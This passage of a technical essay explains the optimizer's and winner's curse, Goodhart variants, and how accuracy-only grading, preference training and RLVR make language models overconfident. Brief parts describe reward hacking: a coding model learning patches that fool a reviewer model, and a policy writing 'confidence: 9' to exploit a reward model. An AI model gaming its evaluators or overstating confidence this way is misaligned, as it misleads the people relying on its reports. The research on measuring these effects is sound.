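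The gap grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. For options of equal value it is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.54 with ten, about 2.5 with 100 and about 3.2 with 1,000.

The expected overstatement is largest when the options have equal true values. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are −2, 0 and 2, it falls to 0.21, and the agent picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original article gave much lower overstatements of 0.22 and 0.05.

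Errors that all the options share do not add to the overestimate caused by choosing the best-looking one. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is half a unit too high on average. If the errors always match, the average overestimate is zero. An agent that misread a question and overrated every candidate answer by the same amount would still be overconfident, but searching through more candidates would not increase its overconfidence.

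### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before the agent has made any estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance τ² (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and the noise has variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

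$$E[\mu_i\mid V_i]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,V_i$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. When true values and noise both have variance 1, the fraction is one half, so the agent should halve every estimate.

An agent that shrinks its estimates using the right prior needs no further correction for having picked the highest one. The raw estimates are unbiased for given true values, but the agent knows only the estimates when it chooses. Each shrunken estimate is the average true value of an option given everything the agent has observed. Those observations already determine which option ranks highest, so learning the ranking adds no information. With three options, the highest raw estimate averages 1.20. Shrinking it by half gives an average of 0.60, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

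Calibration also depends on which estimates are taken into account. Evaluators usually test whether each answer is calibrated given its own estimate, which is a weaker test than whether it is calibrated given all the estimates together. Suppose problems differ in value with variance 1, an agent makes 100 attempts at each, and all the attempts at one problem are equally good. Each attempt's estimate has independent noise of variance 1. Halving the estimate is exactly right for an attempt picked at random, but the highest of the 100 halved estimates is too high by 1.25 on average, because the attempts' estimates differ only by noise. The agent should have used all 100 estimates, which would have given a result close to their average. A system can therefore pass a calibration test on single answers and still be badly overconfident about the best of 100.

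A similar distinction matters in online experiments, where companies launch the product changes that test best. In a study from Meta, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) proved that a Bayesian estimate needs no adjustment for selection when each experiment draws both a new true effect and new data. The estimate does need adjusting if a team tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests.

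When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which option is chosen. A reader's comment on Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. Nine others have labels that are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of the nine noisily labelled boxes holds 45 coins.

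### A wrong prior costs more in a larger search

How well the remedy works depends on how accurate the prior is. Suppose again that true values and noise both have variance 1, but the agent believes the true values have variance 3. It multiplies each estimate by 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

| Number of options | Highest raw estimate | True value of the winner | Agent's estimate of the winner | Overstatement |
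|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.44 | 1.15 |

All the figures are averages. A correct prior would have given the true value in every row. The agent makes the same modelling error throughout, but the resulting overestimate triples as the number of options rises from 3 to 100. An auditor who checked options picked at random would not find the estimates too high on average, as the row for a single option shows.

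Using the wrong prior, like recalibration, doesn't change the order of the options, so the agent still picks the same one. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point about the curse in general in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says the choices may be good even though the agent expects too much of them. The overestimate matters when the agent compares its choice with an option outside the search. If handing the task to a person is worth 2.2, an agent that has searched 100 options will typically go ahead on its own, expecting 2.66 and getting 1.77.

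### Goodhart's Curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined it with the optimizer's curse and called the combination *Goodhart's Curse*. Even without ill will, an agent that searches for high values of a proxy will tend to find the options where the proxy most exceeds the thing it stands for, because those options score highest.

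The same reasoning applies to an agent's estimate of its own error. A wide search tends to select options whose error the agent has underestimated, so having it avoid options it is unsure about may not make it safe. Suppose an agent chooses the highest estimate among 1,000 equally good options. The noise in the estimates has standard deviation 5 for ten of the options and 1 for the rest. The agent believes it is 1 for all of them, so penalising uncertainty doesn't change which one it chooses. Although the agent is right about the noise in 99% of the options, it chooses one of the ten it is wrong about around 95% of the time. With 100 options and one such error, it chooses that option about 31% of the time.

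*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relation to the goal. Each has a different consequence for a system that estimates its own reliability.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that raises the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Shrinkage does not remove the noise, but it lets the system predict how far the chosen option will fall short of its proxy score.

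*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection moves a system into cases where the old relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In one model of this, the proxy's error changes above some threshold, and a system that has data only from cases below the threshold can't estimate the error above it. Recalibration curves and probes carry this risk because developers fit them on ordinary answers, and a long search turns up unusual ones.

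*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which does not improve their learning. Penalising long answers is another case, because it makes trace length a weaker signal of confidence.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. If developers reward a coding model whenever a reviewing model is confident in its patches, training will favour patches that look right to the reviewer, much as a policy can learn to exploit a reward model. The reviewer's accuracy on patches written without this incentive is then weak evidence of its accuracy on these.

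Shrinkage with a fixed prior deals only with the regressional case, where the errors are random and their typical size is known. In the other three cases, optimisation changes the errors.

### Can a system correct for its own selection?

Some Bayesians reply that selection is not a problem for a system that models its uncertainty properly. If its beliefs cover how noisy its estimates are, which regions are unfamiliar and who might be gaming the measure, then maximising expected value already accounts for all of this. The reply is correct for the agent that halves its estimates. It is also partly right for the agent in the table, because that agent could discover its mistake. It expects its raw estimates to have a variance of 4, with 3 from the true values and 1 from noise, but their actual variance is 2. With 100 options, the difference is easy to detect. Subtracting the noise variance from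 2 leaves 1, the correct variance for the prior. Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes* because it estimates the prior from the data.

The repair works because the agent knows the variance of the noise. Another agent might assume that the true values have a variance of 1.5 and the noise has a variance of 0.5. It too multiplies its estimates by 0.75, and the variance of 2 that it expects matches what it observes. It will overstate its choices by the same amounts as in the table, and looking at more options will not reveal the error. To find it, the agent would need to measure the same options again independently or see how its choices turned out.

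The agent could quickly learn to correct its estimate here by observing outcomes. The winner's true value is two thirds of the agent's estimate whether it searches 3 options or 1,000, so a correction learned on small searches would also work on large ones. This depends on the distributions being normal. In the example where 1% of options are flawed, a correction learned on searches of 100 options would be too weak for searches of 1,000, where the agent picks a flawed option three times as often.

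The AI researcher Abram Demski reached a similar conclusion in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), withdrawing his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. Guarantees that it does usually need *realizability*, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski thinks this is unrealistic because an agent is a small part of a much more complicated world. Without realizability, a Bayesian agent can keep making the same error even as evidence of the error accumulates. He prefers to require calibration directly, so that an agent must lower its high estimates if they have often turned out too high. This handles the regressional case, but extreme values are rare, so the agent may have little experience of them when it meets one. The *AISC team report*, on limiting how hard an agent optimises, adds that the best options usually lie away from the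 regions where designers have data, so an agent relies most on its prior where nobody has been able to check it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm. The argument applies where nobody can describe the gap between proxy and goal mathematically. In the table above, the gap is easy to describe and there is no such point. The winner's true value rises with every increase in the search, from 0.60 to 2.29, although the agent's estimate of it becomes less accurate. Random error alone is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate, but not to stop searching. The agent has a reason to stop only if one of the other mechanisms is present, or if the noise varies between options in ways it has missed.

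### Recent corrections and what they assume

Statisticians often call this problem the *winner's curse*, an older name that comes from auctions, and have proposed several ways to correct the winner's estimate. In AI, the problem arises most often on benchmark leaderboards. A model's score is an average over a limited set of tasks, and the top model was probably lucky with them. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this luck by resampling. They draw a random set of tasks smaller than the full benchmark, rank the models again on that set, and record how far the new winner's score on it exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over thousands of draws and scale it down to allow for the smaller sets.

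On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard, the two leaders shared a score of 79.2%. Correcting for this selection effect lowered it to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. In a simulation where the researchers knew each model's true score, the correction method cut the average bias in the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

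The proof assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, that the pool of models is fixed, and that models fall into tiers of exactly equal ability. Xu and colleagues call the assumption of equal tiers an idealisation. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks. If developers have tuned a model to the benchmark, its score will also be too high on every resampled set.

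Shrinkage needs a prior, and Mudd and colleagues tested what happens when that prior is wrong. In simulations where a few true effects were much larger than a normal distribution would allow, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction, because it shrank real successes along with lucky ones. Their version shrinks extreme results less. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, treating the repeat result as the true effect. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with their version. Their approach assumes that very large results are mostly real. If an agent's largest estimates come from its worst errors, the approach would remove the correction from the estimates that most need it.

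The best way to estimate the chosen option's value depends on how different the options are, which the experimenter is trying to find out. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments with different gaps between the options. The raw estimate did best when the gap was large. For smaller gaps they recommend *cross-fitting*, which uses separate parts of the data to choose and to estimate. An experimenter who wants to lose as little as possible by picking the wrong option should choose using the raw estimates from all the data.

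Systems that improve themselves have a further difficulty, because they select again and again on the same test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. For the best of K rewrites in a round, the expected overstatement on fresh questions is

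$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences (the same fraction as in the shrinkage formula), and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For four rewrites κ is 1.03, as in Smith and Winkler's case of four equal options.

With 16 test questions, the loops ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, also overestimated its improvements. When it started from a program it had already optimised and used 16 validation questions, it measured improvements of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

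Hu and Tang then tried to correct the loops' estimates using the loops' own records. Shrinking each accepted gain removed most of the overstatement on average, but in individual settings the corrected figures ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high. The formula assumes fresh questions, but when a set is reused, a rewrite that scored well on it by luck keeps that advantage in every later comparison. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not make the final instructions better. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the bias, and took about a tenth of the resources the loop itself used. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain.

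Fresh data help only if the score on them is unbiased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied cases where the score is biased. An organisation fits a model to past decisions, uses it to find a better policy, and then uses a model to predict how well the new policy will do. In 53 of 55 papers they found in the journal *Management Science*, researchers had evaluated policies with a model in this way. Some had trained a second model on separate data for the evaluation, which removes the effect of random noise. But both models can be wrong in the same direction about kinds of decisions that are rare in the past data, and a new policy may make many such decisions. Both models can then predict a gain that does not exist, even if they are accurate and well calibrated on past decisions.

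The researchers simulated the placement of refugees in cities, and designed the simulation so that no policy could raise employment above what random placement achieved. The standard method predicted gains of about 60%. They recommend evaluating a new policy with real outcomes from past cases in which the decision happened to match it, weighted according to how likely that decision was. This requires knowing the probability of each past decision, as in a randomised trial. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) uses the same kind of evaluation to guide the search for a policy. Its method favours policies whose improvement is likely to pass a later statistical test, which keeps them closer to decisions that people have already tried.

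Language models that grade their own answers are in a similar position, since the same model produces the candidates and the scores. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models pick the best of 128 of their own answers. Scoring each candidate more often and averaging the scores reduces random noise, and a method that compared several candidates at once did this with less computation. Even so, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same candidates. The study estimates that, as computation grows, 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error comes from consistent bias, which further averaging cannot reduce.

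## How training for correct answers makes models overconfident

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas choosing the best-looking of many answers does not. When the score counts only right answers, a model gets no reward for identifying the questions it will probably get wrong.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining to answer. Even a very unlikely guess never scores less than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this incentive to guess is one reason language models still state falsehoods with confidence.

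A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points and p is the chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Few benchmarks have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even its grading instructions could score "I don't know" below a fair reply containing invented facts. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, algorithms and model versions, so the scoring rule can influence a model that never trains on the benchmark. The basic form of RLVR uses this scoring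 rule as the training reward.

Kalai and colleagues tested several models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last four rows of the table are calculated from their published scores, and the final column is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
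| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it makes almost four times as many errors. When the instructions said that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right. It was therefore right about 9% of the time on the questions it would otherwise have skipped, compared with 43% on those it chose to answer. Most of the questions it had skipped were ones it would have got wrong, but grading on accuracy alone gives no credit for skipping them.

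The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on the last four models. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a penalty of 1 for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that one who counts errors would adopt. The experiment does not show how much of today's overconfidence comes from such choices, because nobody trained two versions of a model under different scoring rules.

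An incentive to guess is different from a mistaken estimate of reliability. A student who knows that an answer has a 10% chance of being right will still write it down if a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Grading on accuracy alone therefore explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but the model could still estimate its chances accurately.

The researchers told the models how much credit they would get for declining a question, in order to look for mistaken estimates. At the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models may have overestimated their chances or failed to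 apply the rule. All four date from 2025, but the overconfidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, suggests that newer models can have the same problem.

### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the text that came next, and this penalty discourages overconfidence. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, a model gives its main answer a probability of 70% when that answer is right 60% of the time. The average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the penalty to 0.673, so further training should push the model towards 60%.

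Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind, such as lowering 70% to 60%, would reduce its penalty. They conjecture that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

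To test the theory, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They measured confidence as the share of samples in the largest group, a form of output consistency, and marked the model correct if that group's answer was correct. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

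In one comparison, the pretrained Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was much worse. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The result fits the theory, because fine-tuning on conversations uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining and DPO does not. However, the theory only describes when to expect calibration, and does not prove that other kinds of training must destroy it.

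Reasoning can instead make models underconfident. When pretrained models reasoned before answering school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of their samples gave a different one.

A pretrained model can be well calibrated and still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated model's rate of invented facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. An assistant that learns to say "I don't know" instead becomes more reliable, but its calibration gets worse in the narrow sense that it no longer matches the statistics of its training text.

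### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early and well-known example of a model losing calibration in later training. OpenAI measured GPT-4's token confidence, the probability it gave to each of the options A to D, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much poorer after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

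The two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice sections of a separate set of exams, so the loss of calibration probably came from a change in confidence rather than a loss of knowledge. OpenAI did not test the stages of post-training separately, so it is unclear which stage was responsible.

Later work found one possible cause in the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took pairs of responses, one better than the other, and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, both a standard reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can serve the same purpose, consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the worse one of its pair. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high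 confidence, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

The data used to train reward models generally contain no stated confidence scores, so raters probably never directly taught the models to prefer high ones. A policy can still exploit this preference by writing "confidence: 9", which raises the reward whatever the answer.

To see the effect on a language model, Leng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In one run, no prompts asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the ordinary reward model scored the whole response. The results are averages over six question sets that the model answered directly.

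| Llama 3 8B, stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Trained without confidence prompts | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| Trained with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |

Preference training without confidence prompts had mixed effects, and ECE fell on four of the six sets. When training included confidence prompts, AUROC was close to 0.5 on every set, so the model's stated confidence had almost no connection with whether it was right. AUROC was already poor before this training, at 0.551. Still, the comparison suggests that a biased reward model does the most harm when it scores the confidence statement itself.

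### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

RLVR can raise a model's confidence faster than its accuracy, even though an automatic check doesn't favour confident language. Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

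To separate overconfidence from underconfidence, the researchers used *positive calibration error*, which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, the measures changed differently.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
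| Token confidence, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's token confidence fell, but the part of that error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. For the model's stated confidence, both the ECE and the part due to overconfidence fell as the model became more accurate. Someone looking only at ECE would conclude that RLVR had improved both confidence estimates.

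However, the calibration figures are inconsistent. Positive calibration error is a part of ECE, so it can't be larger, yet for token confidence the positive error is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. After training, the model was right on 42.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, so an average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the reported figure is 0.370. Ma and colleagues probably calculated some of these figures differently. They define token confidence as the probability of the whole response, but a long solution would very rarely have a total probability of 0.88, so the rising averages are more likely to be per token.

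AUROC is the more reliable measure here because it does not depend on how the researchers grouped the answers. It fell for both kinds of confidence, and for stated confidence it ended close to chance. After training, the model solved more problems, but its confidence was less useful for identifying its wrong answers.

### Does accuracy training force a collapse?

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that overconfidence follows from the training objective itself. For a given problem, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y, and let Y⁺ be the set of correct solutions. Training maximises

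$$J=\sum_{y\in Y^{+}}\pi(y)$$

which is the chance of writing a correct solution. Their proposition states that, without a term that rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on one solution.

That is too strong, because the objective permits a collapse onto one solution but does not require it. If a problem has ten correct solutions, a model that writes each of them 10% of the time has J = 1, and so does a model that always writes the same one. According to the full proof in the paper's appendix, every distribution over correct solutions is equally good. The proof arrives at a single solution only because it then considers only the corners of the set of possible distributions.

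Even after a complete collapse, the model's 100% confidence would be accurate on the problems it trained on, because at the optimum it always solves them. Overconfidence arises on problems the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that near-certainty spreads from the training problems to similar ones, where the same approach may fail. This is plausible, but it depends on how networks generalise and does not follow from the training objective.

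The way training approaches the optimum can explain some of the concentration. Consider a very simple model with one adjustable score for each solution, where a higher score means a higher probability. In basic reinforcement learning, the average update to the score of solution i is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(R_i-J)$$

where R is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model writes one correct solution 40% of the time, another correct solution 20% of the time, and a wrong one 40% of the time. Then J is 0.6, and the updates are in the proportions +0.16, +0.08 and −0.24. Both correct solutions gain, but the more common one gains twice as much, so the model increasingly favours it over an equally good alternative.

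As J approaches 1, these updates shrink towards zero, so the model can reach perfect accuracy while still using both solutions. How far its range of solutions narrows in practice depends on the algorithm, the number of samples, and whether developers also reward variety or penalise large changes to the model.

### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

If the penalty used in pretraining favours calibration, fine-tuning on correct answers should do less harm than RLVR. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and judgements of whether a prompt was safe. Confidence was the probability of the *decision token*, the single token that states the model's choice. Averaged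 over the three models and four test sets, two of which the researchers had kept out of training, the results were:

| Qwen3 models, decision-token confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| After RLVR | 86.0% | 0.133 |

RLVR improved accuracy more than fine-tuning did, but fine-tuning gave much better calibration. The starting models in this study were already overconfident, so RLVR did not create the overconfidence. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum was about 98% before RLVR and 99% after, so ECE improved almost entirely because the models made fewer mistakes.

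The comparison varies more than the training method, because the fine-tuned models learned to give their choice immediately while the RLVR models learned to reason first. Reasoning alone could account for much of the difference in confidence. A fairer test would fine-tune a model on worked reasoning as well, or have both kinds of model answer directly.

Two further experiments suggest that reasoning does matter. In the first, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, the models assigned the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right.

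In the second, they took a question that a model had answered with near-total confidence and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite choice on a different question. The models switched to the new choice in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and their confidence stayed close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token merely copies a conclusion already in the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the text points to an option and is only weak evidence that the option is right.

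The swap supports this diagnosis well, since the models followed reasoning that was not about the question they were answering. The researchers argue less convincingly that RLVR fails to fix the problem because almost every response is overconfident, leaving no well-calibrated responses to reinforce. But RLVR's basic reward ignores confidence, so it would not favour well-calibrated responses even if the model produced many of them.

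If the decision token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning, an engineer needs another way to measure the model's uncertainty, such as sampling several complete chains of reasoning and checking how often they reach the same conclusion. Swapping the reasoning shows that the decision token doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether that uncertainty can still be detected earlier in the response.

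### When outputs sharpen, agreement rises

Training can also make agreement between samples a misleading sign of accuracy. Yax and colleagues found that estimates trained to predict accuracy tend to follow output consistency on unfamiliar questions. Training for correct answers often *sharpens* a model's outputs, concentrating probability on the answers the model already favoured. These findings imply that an estimate that tracks consistency will rise as outputs sharpen, whether or not accuracy does.

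A model's confidence can be measured by how often its sampled answers agree. If, before training, a model gives its favoured answer 60% of the time on each of a set of new two-choice questions, and that answer is right on 60% of the questions, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If training then raises the favoured answer's share to 95% on every question without changing which answer the model favours, a single sampled answer is right 59% of the time, up from 52%. The most common answer is still right 60% of the time, but confidence has risen by 35 points.

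This inference still needs a direct test, because Yax and colleagues kept the answering model fixed while they trained their predictors. The nearest evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence as agreement between samples and found many post-trained models overconfident on that measure. A direct test would follow one model through reinforcement learning and check at intervals whether its self-estimate moves with its accuracy or with the agreement between its samples.

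Sharpening can improve calibration when a model starts out underconfident. In the pretrained models that reasoned through school maths, agreement was lower than the rate at which the most common answer was right. Sharpening such a model at first brings agreement closer to accuracy, and causes overconfidence only if training continues after the two match. This may be why the post-trained models in the same study were still underconfident on school maths when they reasoned, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

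### Is the information lost or only mis-scaled?

Recalibration can correct an overconfident model's confidence scores if the model still tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Rescaling the scores cannot restore that difference if training has removed it.

Some early evidence suggested that the model's probabilities were wrongly scaled. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. Using a single higher temperature, which flattens the model's token probabilities, largely corrected this on several tests. More recent methods such as *DiCal* (2026) also recalibrate post-trained models without changing their parameters. But, as explained earlier, a low ECE after recalibration doesn't prove that useful information survived.

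AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, is a better indication of whether recalibration can help. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, token confidence kept most of its ability to rank answers, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749, so recalibration could still produce useful probabilities from it. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is chance, so recalibration could extract little useful information from it.

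Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained a small network to predict accuracy from the RLVR model's outputs, and it reached an average AUROC of only 0.575. They conclude that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations so much that later correction is ineffective. But the network's input was only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, not the model's activations. It also did worse than the model's ordinary token confidence, which comes from the same kind of data and had an AUROC of 0.749. The low score is therefore better evidence that the predictor was weak than that the model's representations were damaged.

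Other results suggest that confidence can still carry information about correctness after training, but in a form that the usual measurement misses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, RLVR lowered the AUROC of token confidence before reasoning from 0.594 to 0.320, which means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than correct ones. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, which is further from chance than before training. Ordinary recalibration would not have fixed the reversal, because it preserves the order of the answers. An engineer would need fresh graded answers to discover the reversal.

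Similarly, probes on the small chat models described earlier found information about the models' errors that their stated confidence did not reflect. GPT-5-mini tended to decline questions it would mostly have got wrong, which also shows that a heavily trained model can retain and use information about its own reliability.

In these cases, at least some of the information survived post-training, although stated confidence and the decision token often did not reflect it. We cannot tell from these cases how much was lost, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 after training might have scored 0.7 or 0.85 before. To measure the loss, researchers would need to fit a new probe of the same design at several points during reinforcement learning and test each one on the same questions. They would also need to account for the problems the model learns to solve during training, because the remaining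 errors may be harder to detect.

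## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR bases the reward only on the answer, so a model doesn't reduce its reward by overstating its chance of being right. Developers can change this by making the reward depend on the stated confidence too. It is difficult to design a reward that is highest when the model both answers as accurately as it can and reports its true chance of being right.

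### Why the Brier score favours honesty

Some natural ways of scoring confidence encourage exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the gap between confidence and outcome, so that a right answer given at 70% confidence receives a penalty of 0.3 and a wrong one receives 0.7. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reports 70%, but only 0.30 if it reports 100%.

The Brier score squares the gap, which removes this advantage. If the true chance of being right is p and the model reports q, the expected penalty is

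$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, so the penalty is lowest when q = p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. In the example, the average penalty is now 0.21 for reporting 70% and still 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The logarithmic score also rewards accurate confidence. For an answer given with confidence q, the penalty is −ln q if it is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. This penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

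Proper scoring rules can also guide fine-tuning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to each confidence value it could write. The paper proves that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being right.

### A perfect score for a deliberate error

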